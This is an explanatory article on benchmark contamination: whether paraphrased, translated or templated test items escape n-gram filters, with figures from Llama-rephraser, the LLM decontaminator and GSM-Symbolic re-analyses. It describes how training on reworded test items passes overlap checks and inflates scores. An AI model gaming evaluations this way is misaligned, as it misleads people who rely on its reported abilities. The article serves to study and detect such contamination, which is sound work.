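# Whether paraphrased and perturbed test items count as uncontaminated

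## What contamination is and what a rewritten test item is meant to fix

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers and a scoring rule. Researchers report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly as a measure of some skill. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics with short word problems, and MMLU tests 57 academic subjects with multiple-choice questions. The percentage indicates how well a model would do on new questions only if the model works out its answers instead of recalling them. That assumption has become hard to defend, because language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and the well-known benchmarks are on the web too.

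Test items get into training text by several routes. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, names web pages that quote the items, synthetic training data that developers build from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions. Many benchmark makers put a "canary string" in their files, a unique run of characters that marks the file for exclusion from training. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce such strings. Their training data therefore probably included some text containing the strings, though that text may have been discussion of a benchmark rather than the benchmark itself.

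Contamination is the presence in training data of test items, or equivalent material, that raises the test score without a matching gain in the skill tested. Exposure is weaker and means only that a model, or its owner, had access to a test item before the test. Exposure can be harmless. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, found that a substantial part of LAMBADA, a fill-in-the-blank test, was in the model's training data. Yet the model's score on the items without overlap was within 0.5% of its score on the whole test.

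Other researchers define contamination differently. Under the broadest definition in *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a model is contaminated if it trained on data from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a random split, so ordinary practice questions would contaminate it. *IronLLM* (2026) uses a much narrower definition, in which a training example has to match a test item in both meaning and evaluation target, and independently written related questions do not count. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) leave training data out of the definition and call a model contaminated when its benchmark score is higher than its results on a comparable test would predict. This approach has merit, because a developer can inflate a score without training on any test items, by choosing among candidate models according to their benchmark results. But it doesn't identify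 the source of the inflation, which matters to anyone deciding whether an old test item is safe to reuse.

### How n-gram filters work

The usual defence is to search the training data for the test items and delete any matches. The developer indexes every n-gram in the test items, meaning every run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and then searches the training texts for those runs. Brown and colleagues used runs of 13 words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They deleted each match along with a window of 200 characters around it, but skipped runs that occurred in more than ten training documents, because most of those were legal boilerplate or common phrases.

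Suppose the test contains this problem:

> A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?

Suppose a web page in the training data reads "Monday puzzle: a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls, so what does she take home?" It shares a run of exactly 13 words with the test item, so the filter catches it. Another page reads "With six trays of a dozen rolls each out of the oven, a baker sells fifty. What number remains?" The longest run it shares with the test item is two words ("rolls each" or "a baker"). The filter misses this page, although anyone who learned the answer from it would know the answer to the test item.

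Later filters are more refined. The one in *K2-Horizon* starts from an 8-token match, extends it token by token, gives rare runs more weight than common ones, and deletes the whole document if the overlap score reaches 0.85. In the main count it removed 88,625 documents, and most of the matches were near-exact copies. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a graded check that takes 50-character stretches from a test item and labels the item "dirty" if at least 80% of them occur in the corpus and "clean" if fewer than 20% do. All of these methods compare strings, and the K2 Team concedes that its filter will miss paraphrased or translated items.

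Filters do miss rephrased test questions in practice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) describes three filters that were run together: for exact question-answer pairs, for documents with more than 40% overlap in runs of 20 tokens, and for canary strings. Rephrased questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, still remained in the training data. One sign of this was a transcript in which the model's faulty working led to a sum of 60,671, but the model then wrote the correct answer, 237.

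Filters also produce false positives, so a shared string is a reason to inspect an item but little evidence of contamination by itself. Brown and colleagues' search flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension tests. When they checked the overlaps by hand, they found the source passages in the training data but none of the questions or answers.

### From paraphrase to new item

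The cleanest remedy is to write new questions, but good ones are expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, note that the 448 expert-written science questions in the GPQA benchmark cost over $120,000, or about $270 each. Variants, which are items made by changing an existing test item, are appealing because a language model can write them for almost nothing. They differ widely in how much they change the original, as the baker's problem (72 rolls minus 50, answer 22) can show.

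A paraphrase changes the wording or language of a test item but keeps its meaning and answer, as in the "six trays of a dozen" version above. A model that has stored the answer 22 will still get the item right if it can match the new wording to the original question.

A template instance puts new names or numbers into the item's fixed structure: "A potter fills 9 shelves with 15 mugs each and sells 80 mugs. How many mugs are left?" The answer is now 55, so the stored answer of 22 is useless, but the stored routine, "multiply the first two numbers, subtract the third", works as well on the potter problem as it did on the baker problem.

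The old routine also fails on a structural variant: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells them only in bags of 5. How many rolls are left when she can fill no more bags?" The right answer is 2, the remainder when 72 is divided by 5, but the old routine gives 67.

The writer of a new item works from the test's specification rather than from an existing item. If the specification is for two-step word problems in whole numbers below 100, the writer might produce "A choir of 48 stands in 4 equal rows, and 3 singers leave the front row. How many are left in that row?" The answer is 9. A model may have been trained on thousands of problems of this kind, but no answer or routine it stored from the baker's problem fits this one.

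In theory, the further a rewritten item is from the original, the less a model that has seen the original should be able to reuse. But it also becomes harder to be sure that the two items are equally difficult. For example, a child or a model that multiplies and subtracts easily may still fail at division with a remainder.

### Three meanings of "uncontaminated"

A researcher who calls a rewritten item uncontaminated may mean that its exact string was never in the training data. This is easy to establish, since a paraphrase written this morning cannot be in last year's corpus. It is also the only one of the three claims that an n-gram filter can support.

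The researcher may instead mean that exposure to the source item gives no advantage on the rewritten one. The exposure advantage is an exposed model's accuracy on a set of items minus the accuracy the same model would have had without exposure, and the claim is that it is zero for the rewritten items. A brand-new string does not guarantee this, as the stored 22 shows.

"Uncontaminated" may also imply that the rewritten item still measures the same skill at the same difficulty. Sun and colleagues point out that a rewrite can easily remove the advantage of memorisation without meeting this condition. Turning GSM8K into a history quiz would give a model that memorised GSM8K no advantage, but the quiz would no longer measure arithmetic. Leaving the benchmark unchanged preserves what it measures but does not remove the advantage.

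People who propose variants as a substitute for new items need the claims about advantage and difficulty to both be true, but the evidence they most often have is for the claim about strings.

### What the gap between originals and variants measures

A common test of whether a benchmark has leaked is to compare a model's accuracy on the original items with its accuracy on rewritten variants. Some studies have also treated a drop on the variants as a sign that the rewriting worked. Both uses of this comparison are flawed, as simple algebra shows.

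Let $u_O$ and $u_V$ be the accuracies that a model would have had on originals and variants without any exposure, and let $e_O$ and $e_V$ be its exposure advantages on the two sets. By the definition of exposure advantage, the exposed model scores $u_O + e_O$ on the originals and $u_V + e_V$ on the variants. Subtract one from the other:

$$(u_O + e_O) - (u_V + e_V) = (u_O - u_V) + (e_O - e_V)$$

The left side is the visible gap. The first bracket on the right is the difficulty shift, which is the difference in accuracy between originals and variants for a model that has seen neither. The second bracket is the exposure advantage on the originals minus the exposure advantage on the variants, so any advantage that is equal on both sets cancels out.

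Suppose a model would score 60 on both the original items and the variants without exposure, and exposure lifts the originals to 90 and the variants to 80. The leak has added 30 points to the original score and 20 to the variant score. Because the gap between the two scores is only 10 points, a reader could mistake 10 points for the full effect of the leak and 80 for the uncontaminated score. The first row of the table below shows this case, and the other rows show invented cases in which the comparison misleads in other ways.

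| Case | Unexposed: originals / variants | Exposed: originals / variants | Visible gap | Difficulty shift | Advantage: originals / variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the advantage carries over | 60 / 60 | 90 / 80 | 10 | 0 | 30 / 20 |
| All of it carries over | 60 / 60 | 90 / 90 | 0 | 0 | 30 / 30 |
| Harder variants, exposure has no effect | 60 / 50 | 60 / 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Easier variants hide the advantage | 60 / 75 | 80 / 85 | −5 | −15 | 20 / 10 |

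The models in the first and third rows show the same 10-point gap, but only one has gained from exposure. Sun and colleagues similarly object that, without the score from before contamination, nobody can tell how large an accuracy drop would be enough. In the first row, a drop of 30 points would have been enough.

Outside a controlled experiment, researchers lack the unexposed scores and have to estimate the difficulty shift some other way. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the items without overlap than on the whole test. The smaller model showed a similar drop, so they suspected that the overlapping items were simply easier, though they could not prove it.

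Dekoninck and colleagues use a panel of 20 other models to estimate what score on the original benchmark usually goes with a given score on the reference set. In their illustration, a model scores 72% on the originals and 60% on the reference set, a raw gap of 12 points. Based on the other models' results, a model that scores 60% on the reference set should score 37% on the originals, so the corrected excess is 35 points. The correction accounts for differences in difficulty, but not for any advantage that carries over to the reference set. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore compare against rephrased items, freshly generated items and a different benchmark of the same skill, because an advantage that carries over to the rephrased items may still show up in the other two comparisons.

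Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that most of the question-answer pairs in CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts, were in the training corpus. Staff changed 100 items by hand, for instance by asking for the second-lowest series instead of the second-highest, and relied on their own judgement to try to keep the difficulty about the same. Claude Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored higher on the changed items, and Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed much. This is decent evidence against rote recall, because the old answers would now be wrong, but weaker evidence that contamination gave no advantage at all. If the changed items were a few points easier, which would fit with three models from three companies all scoring higher on them, the result could look like the last row of the table.

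### Two experimental directions

Instead of guessing whether a model has seen a benchmark, researchers can expose it deliberately. They take a model with no known exposure to the benchmark, record its accuracy, train it further on chosen items and test it again. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained on rewritten items and tested on the originals to see whether paraphrases that pass an n-gram filter can still inflate a score. Sun and colleagues trained on originals and tested on rewritten items to see whether rewriting a leaked test removes the advantage. A large effect in one experiment makes an effect in the other plausible, but doesn't show how large it would be.

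Repeated audits need experiments that train on originals and test on variants, because the model's owner may have kept the items from an earlier round. When the auditor returns with rewritten items, they need to know how far training on the old ones would raise the score. Experiments that train on variants and test on originals don't measure this.

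## Models trained on paraphrased test questions: the 2023 Llama-rephraser experiment

In November 2023, Yang and colleagues trained small open models on reworded benchmark questions and got scores comparable to those of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. An n-gram filter found nothing wrong with the training data. LMSYS's *Catch me if you can!*, the blog post that announced the result, called the model Llama-rephraser and jokingly presented it as a possible breakthrough before explaining the trick. (LMSYS is the research group behind Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models.)

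A stronger language model reworded each test item, or translated it into another language, and the team kept only versions that the overlap check did not flag. One GSM8K item is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and she eats three for her "morning meal", but the numbers, steps and answer ($18) are unchanged.

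Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter (7B) and 13-billion-parameter (13B) versions of Meta's Llama 2 on the rewritten items, then tested them on the originals. For programming, they used CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks that each require completing a Python function.

Models trained directly on the test items scored 100% on all three benchmarks, so the table below uses 100% as the reference point. Its last column shows how much of the gap between the untrained score and 100% the 13B model closed by training on the rewrites alone.

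| Benchmark | Training items | 7B: before / after | 13B: before / after | Share of possible gain, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reworded | 14.6 / 86.7 | 28.7 / 95.3 | 93% |
| MMLU | Question reworded | 45.3 / 88.5 | 54.8 / 89.9 | 78% |
| MMLU | Question and options reworded | 45.3 / 82.0 | 54.8 / 85.9 | 69% |
| MMLU | Question in Chinese | 45.3 / 91.1 | 54.8 / 93.7 | 86% |
| MMLU | Question and options in Chinese | 45.3 / 74.3 | 54.8 / 80.9 | 58% |
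| HumanEval | Rewritten in Python | 32.9 / 67.7 | 36.0 / 81.1 | 70% |
| HumanEval | Translated into five other programming languages | 32.9 / 59.8 | 36.0 / 67.1 | 49% |
| HumanEval | Translated into C | 32.9 / 45.7 | 36.0 / 48.2 | 19% |

GPT-4's score on HumanEval was 67.0, so the 13B model beat it by 14 points after training on Python rewrites.

The advantage mostly shrinks as the rewrite moves further from the original. On MMLU, the 13B model lost 4 points when the answer options were reworded along with the question, and another 5 when both were in Chinese. On HumanEval, C translations gave it about a quarter of the gain that Python rewrites did.

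One exception to this pattern is that translating only the question into Chinese led to higher scores than rewording it in English. This is probably because the answer options stayed the same, so a model could learn the right one with little need for the question.

The C result may also not be due to distance alone. A model trained only on C may get worse at writing Python, which would lower its score regardless of how much it had memorized about the tasks. Training on all five languages together raised the score to 67.1, but it also gave the models five versions of each task instead of one.

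### How much of the gain came from the leaked answers

These models had extreme exposure to paraphrased test questions. For MMLU, Yang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs (full passes) on the rewritten test set, without mixing in a large amount of other text. A developer who accidentally collects a paraphrase from the web might train on it once, among trillions of other words.

The before and after scores for MMLU and GSM8K also come from different procedures. The models were tested 5-shot before training, with five solved examples preceding each question, and 0-shot afterward, with only the question. This difference probably doesn't exaggerate the gain, because solved examples tend to help an untrained model. A more serious problem is that no comparison model was given the same amount of training on other questions of the same kind. Such a model would also have learned the answer format,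 and perhaps some arithmetic, so the jump from 14.6 to 86.7 on GSM8K could in principle include some legitimate learning.

Dekoninck and colleagues added the missing control by splitting GSM8K into two halves, training on paraphrases of one half, and testing 5-shot on the original wording of both. After five epochs, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 64.6% on the half it had seen in paraphrase. This was 50.4 points higher than on the other half, which implies a score of about 14% there. Before training on the paraphrases, the model had scored 22.7% on the benchmark. The training had apparently made it worse at GSM8K questions it hadn't seen, so better arithmetic can't explain its gain on the paraphrased half.

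They also tried a milder version, training for a single epoch with unrelated instructions and answers mixed in. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the seen and unseen halves for Llama 2 and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

| Training | Llama 2 7B: originals / paraphrases | Phi-2: originals / paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Five epochs, test items only | 79.4 / 50.4 | 36.0 / 20.0 |
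| One epoch, mixed with other data | 50.7 / 20.7 | 12.1 / 6.3 |

Training on paraphrases produced 41% to 63% of the gap that training on exact copies did, so paraphrasing reduced the effect a lot but did not remove it. Phi-2 had less room to improve because it already scored 58.9% before this training.

The number of epochs does not reliably predict the size of the effect, however. When Llama 2 trained for one epoch on the original items alone, the gap was 7.9 points, compared with 50.7 after one epoch with other data mixed in. Even the lighter exposure was fine-tuning, a short extra round of training at the end, where test items have much more influence than they would if scattered through the main training corpus. A later study of the corpus behind Olmo 3, an open model, examines the effect of realistic doses.

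Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested translation independently in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. They translated three benchmarks into seven languages and trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-7B on one benchmark in one language at a time. They then tested the models in English, using 0-shot prompts both before and after training, which avoids the mismatch in Yang and colleagues' procedure. Llama 3 scored 63.8% on MMLU before training, 98.0% after training on the English originals, and between 65.3% (German) and 80.6% (Spanish) after training on translations. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, training on translations raised its score much more, from 42.0% to between 81.7% and 95.1%.

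Yao and colleagues found mixed evidence that the distance between languages matters. They conclude that European languages carry more over to English than Asian ones, but for Llama 3 on MMLU, German gave the smallest gain of the seven languages, almost 6 points less than Chinese. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Korean and Chinese translations left Llama 3 below its untrained score. Llama 3 8B had produced the translations itself, and Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translations explain the uneven results on ARC-Challenge. A bad translation can lose the answer, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of language distance from that of translation quality.

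### When the paraphrase is the leaked version

Comparing a model's scores on original and paraphrased questions can miss contamination if the model has trained on paraphrases. Dekoninck and colleagues prepared two sets of paraphrases with different instructions, one for training and one for testing. After they corrected for difficulty, the Llama 2 model trained on the first set did about as well on the second set as on the original questions. This comparison therefore showed no sign of inflation, although the true inflation was 50 points. When they compared the originals with newly generated questions instead, they estimated the inflation at 55.7 points.

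Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the answers from these experiments across four benchmarks. For the eight models trained on paraphrases, the score gap between originals and paraphrases was 9.1 points smaller than for models without this training, so a check based on that gap flagged none of them. The gap between paraphrases and newly generated items was 33.4 points. Two models trained only on the benchmarks' official practice questions showed almost no effect in either comparison, though this is a small sample.

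In this case, the whole advantage carries over to the variants, so it doesn't show up in the gap between original and variant scores. If a model's owner has trained on one set of paraphrases, repeating the audit with a second set of paraphrases of the same items offers little protection, at least after heavy training.

### A detector that compares meanings

Since string matching misses paraphrases, Yang and colleagues proposed a filter that compares meanings, which they call the LLM decontaminator. It works in two steps:

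1. An embedding model turns every training text and every test item into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each test item, the program picks out the *k* training texts with the most similar vectors.
2. A strong language model such as GPT-4 reads the test item next to each of those *k* texts and answers "True" if the text could be a rewording of the item, or "False" if not.

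The first step reduces the number of GPT-4 judgements needed. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, has about 20,000 texts, so checking each against all 164 tasks in HumanEval would take more than three million judgements. With *k* set to 1, as it was for this dataset, 164 are enough.

The second step is needed because no single similarity threshold works for every subject. A threshold of 0.8 separates paraphrases from other questions fairly well in abstract algebra, where the questions all resemble each other, but it misses paraphrases in sociology. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes many unrelated algebra questions count as matches.

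To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues assembled 200 pairs of questions for each of three MMLU subjects (algebra, sociology and US history) and for HumanEval. In each set, 100 pairs matched an original with its rewrite and 100 were random. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pairs that are rewrites with the share of rewrites that the method flags. A perfect method scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a method that finds no rewrites scores 0.

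| Method | MMLU, English rewrites | MMLU, Chinese rewrites | HumanEval, Python rewrites | HumanEval, C translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 | not tested | not tested |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

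The decontaminator is the only method that scores well in every column. The zeros for the overlap check are less informative than they look, because the team had already discarded any rewrite that such a check caught. They show that paraphrases can pass the check, but not how often paraphrases on the web do.

The test was probably also easier than real use. Most random pairs have little in common, whereas a search through a large corpus returns the nearest texts, many of which will be similar but different questions. The prepared pairs also provide little evidence of whether the first step, the embedding search, finds the right text. If the search misses a translated item, GPT-4 never judges it.

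### What the detector found in public datasets

Yang and colleagues ran the decontaminator on datasets used to train models. It found matches for 31 of HumanEval's 164 tasks (18.9%) in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of source code. It found 26 (15.9%) in StarCoder-Data, a code corpus derived from The Stack, and 14 (8.5%) in the GitHub portion of RedPajama, a general training corpus. These counts come from small samples. The StarCoder-Data sample was 2.4 gigabytes out of 783, so a search of the whole corpus could have found more matches but not fewer. StarCoder's developers had already removed files that contained HumanEval's task descriptions or solutions.

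The decontaminator matched 21 tasks, or 12.8%, to texts in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model rather than collected from the web. A language model that has seen a benchmark, or just many common exercises, can write near-copies of test items into new training data without anyone intending it. Rates outside programming varied widely, from 15.4% of the MATH benchmark's test problems matched to texts in MathInstruct, a set of maths exercises, to only 0.5% of MMLU matched to texts in part of FLAN, a general instruction dataset.

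Some of these matches are exact or nearly exact copies that an ordinary n-gram filter would catch. The published example from The Stack repeats a HumanEval task and its solution almost word for word, and those from MathInstruct copy test questions exactly and add a request to write a program.

Other matches are probably coincidences. One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, and nearly the same function appears in an exercise in another training set and in many programming tutorials. MATH's training and test sets both include the question of how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. A model that learns to compute Fibonacci numbers from a tutorial has learned a real skill, even if it then needs little reasoning to get the test item right.

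About 18.9% is a reasonable estimate of the share of HumanEval tasks that had a close equivalent in that sample, but it doesn't measure how much the score was inflated. Measuring that would require knowing how each match affected the model's accuracy on the item and on similar unseen tasks. The Olmo 3 study revisits this question with a 2025 corpus.

### The call for one-time exams

The decontaminator needs access to the training data, which many developers keep secret, so Yang and colleagues don't offer it as a full solution. They call for "fresh one-time exams", meaning questions that are unpublished before the test and never reused after it. Their example is Codeforces, a website that holds regular programming contests with new problems. They also want benchmarks to change as fast as the models do.

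Their experiment supports part of this proposal by showing that a model can learn the answer to a test item from a paraphrase of it. A developer therefore can't certify a model as clean just because no test string appears in its training data. A new exam avoids the problem, since neither the questions nor any rewording of them existed when the model was trained. Yang and colleagues didn't test the easier option of rewording the exam for a model that has learned from the originals, but Sun and colleagues later did.

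Yang and colleagues also left open whether a question with new numbers should count as contamination. They found such a pair in GSM8K. In the test item, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The answer is the father and brother's combined age now, which is 50. A training item has the same structure, but with Diane, who is 16 and will turn 30, and the answer is 47. As with the baker and the potter, a model that memorised the training item could reuse the steps but not the answer. Yang and colleagues suspected that models trained on such pairs would memorise the solution pattern and do poorly on anything that departs from it.

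## Changing names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluations

Yang and colleagues found the Emil and Diane problems already in GSM8K. A year later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, deliberately created many problems of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, and tested 25 language models on the resulting questions. Most of the models did worse than on the original questions.

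Mirzadeh and colleagues mainly argued that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically, but they also offered contamination as one explanation for the drop in scores. If contamination did contribute, new names and numbers remove at least part of the advantage a model gets from having seen the test items. Two later re-analyses found that much of the drop could be due to noise or harder arithmetic.

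### From question to template

To make a template, an annotator marks the names and numbers that can change in a GSM8K test question, specifies the values each can take, and writes conditions that keep the question sensible. A common condition is that a division leaves no remainder, so that the answer is a whole number. A program then draws values that meet the conditions and calculates the new answer.

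One template is about a woman who gets out a bag of blocks, a bin of stuffed animals and a tower of rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls. Given the new total number of toys, the solver must work out how many balls came in the tube. The table shows the allowed ranges, the original numbers, a published instance about someone called Valeria, and an invented third instance.

| Quantity | Allowed range | Original | Valeria | Invented instance |
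|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 5–100 | 31 | 71 | 12 |
| Stuffed animals | 5–100 | 8 | 47 | 85 |
| Rings | 5–100 | 9 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100–500 | 62 | 238 | 262 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 85–200 | 14 | 90 | 125 |

The method is always to add the first three numbers and subtract their sum from the total. That gives 62 − 48 = 14 in the original, 238 − 148 = 90 for Valeria and 262 − 137 = 125 in the third. As with the baker and the potter, the versions share only the method.

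Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the templates with a program, read ten random instances of each, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

### How the 25 models scored

The 5,000 instances form 50 sets, each with one instance of every template, so each model gets 50 variant scores to compare with its score on the 100 originals. GSM-Symbolic tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four OpenAI models. Every prompt began with the same eight solved examples.

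Scores varied noticeably from set to set. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. By the team's count, the original score was above the middle of the variant scores for 21 of the 25 models, often by more than one standard deviation. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Originals | Variants (mean of 50 sets) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50.0 | 25.6 | −24.4 |
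| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | −11.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | −6.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | −5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 74.6 | +13.6 |

The first and last rows are probably mistakes. In the full results, five base models have exactly the same variant average and standard deviation as their chat versions, which is very unlikely to be chance. Gemma 7B has the same variant average (25.6) as its chat version, which scored only 33 on the originals, and Llama 3 8B has the same variant average (74.6) as its chat version, which scored 74. Both extremes disappeared when Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma 7B scored 48.0 on the originals and 47.7 on the variants, and Llama 3 8B scored 55.0 and 47.4.

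Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. With only the names changed, the original score was much closer to the middle of the variant scores. With only the numbers changed, the average fell and the spread grew. A model that had memorized the answers would show this pattern, because a new name leaves the answer intact and a new number usually doesn't. A model that had never seen GSM8K would also show it if it made more mistakes with the new numbers.

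Other versions lengthen the problem by adding one or two clauses. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The second takes 25% off any bill above $10, so it costs $18. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 82.1% on the ordinary variants to 64.8% with one extra clause and 44.8% with two, while o1-preview stayed above 92% on all three. A model that had never seen the test questions would probably also find the longer problems harder, so these drops provide little evidence either way about contamination.

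The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, which adds a statement that looks relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini fell from 85% on the originals to 18% on GSM-NoOp, and o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 77.4%. Including eight solved instances of the same template in the prompt, each without the distracting statement, did not reliably help.

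### Contamination as a hypothesis

Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred possible contamination from the scores, without examining any training data. The identity in the first section implies that contamination explains the whole drop in scores only if the new numbers are no harder than the old ones.

Phi-3.5-mini dropped 5.9 points. If the variants were 4 points harder, exposure would account for only about 2 points of the drop. The full advantage from exposure could still be much larger if most of it carried over to the variants.

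The identity also describes the accuracy a model would have on average. A score on 100 questions can differ from that average by several points by chance, so the 5.9 points may also include noise.

### How much of the drop is noise

Soon after *GSM-Symbolic* appeared, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, asked how much the scores should vary by chance. (ICLR is a machine-learning conference with a track for blog posts.) Suppose a model answers each of $N$ questions correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution with variance

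$$N p (1-p).$$

With 100 questions and $p = 0.8$, the standard deviation is 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points, so the 12-point gap between Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores is unremarkable. The scores varied less than this formula predicts, probably because some templates are harder than others. For example, a model that always solved the same 80 templates and always failed the other 20 would score 80 on every set.

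The score on the originals is also uncertain, because each template has only one original. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of 100 originals right. The formula that Ivanova and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93% for its true accuracy, and its average of 82.1% on the variants falls within that range.

They then tested each model with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a difference this large would arise if the true accuracy were the same on both sets. At the usual 5% threshold, Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and the first chat version of Mistral 7B did significantly worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are based on the doubtful duplicated figures.

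Ivanova and colleagues also tested for a general trend across models. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so they picked one chat model from each of seven families. The trend was just significant with the largest model from each family (p = 0.047) and not quite significant with the smallest (p = 0.078). By contrast, every model's drop on GSM-NoOp was significant.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a model that really understands a question should solve it whatever the names are, so there should be almost no chance variation to allow for. That may be a fair standard for reasoning, but it doesn't help identify contamination, because a model can make occasional slips without having seen the test.

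Fisher's test ignores the link between each original question and its 50 variants, and a better test would take the templates into account. If each original were just one more instance of its template, the 100 originals would behave like a 51st set, and the spread of scores on the other 50 sets would measure the variation expected by chance. Phi-3-medium's drop of 6.5 points was not significant in Fisher's test, but it is 2.3 times the standard deviation of that model's scores on the variant sets.

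### A statistical model with a baseline for each template

Długosz and colleagues built such a test. They reran 20 of the 21 open models and recorded whether each answer was right, then fitted this equation to each model's answers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_t + \beta v$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $a$ is the model's general level, $b_t$ is an adjustment for template $t$, and $v$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The adjustment, called a random effect, gives each template its own baseline, so that a template's difficulty applies equally to the original and its variants. With that difficulty accounted for, $\beta$ is the effect of being a variant.

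The odds ratio, $e^\beta$, is below 1 if the variants are harder for the model. For Microsoft's Phi-2 it was 0.23. On a template where Phi-2 has a 50% chance of solving the original, the odds fall from 1 to 0.23, so its chance of solving a variant is about 19%.

To check whether chance could explain an effect, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation, 2,000 times for each model. If $\beta$ often changed sign between refits, the effect could easily be chance. They drew whole templates because the 50 instances of a template are far from independent.

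Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the drop was significant for the eight in the table. The last two columns come from a second analysis, which adjusts for the size of the numbers.

| Model | Originals / variants | p | p, corrected for 20 tests | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for number size | p, adjusted for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 / 39.7 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 | <0.001 |
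| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 / 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 / 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (chat) | 36.0 / 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 / 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 / 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 / 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
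| Gemma 7B (chat) | 31.0 / 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |

The correction is needed because 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average even when no model has a real drop. The Holm–Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. Phi-3.5-mini's p-value of 0.013 is multiplied by 19 and becomes about 0.25, well above the 0.05 threshold, so only Phi-2's drop remains significant.

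Some of the other 19 models may also have a real drop. The chat version of Llama 3 8B lost 7.1 points, which was not significant even before the correction, so a test with only 100 originals can easily miss a real effect of that size.

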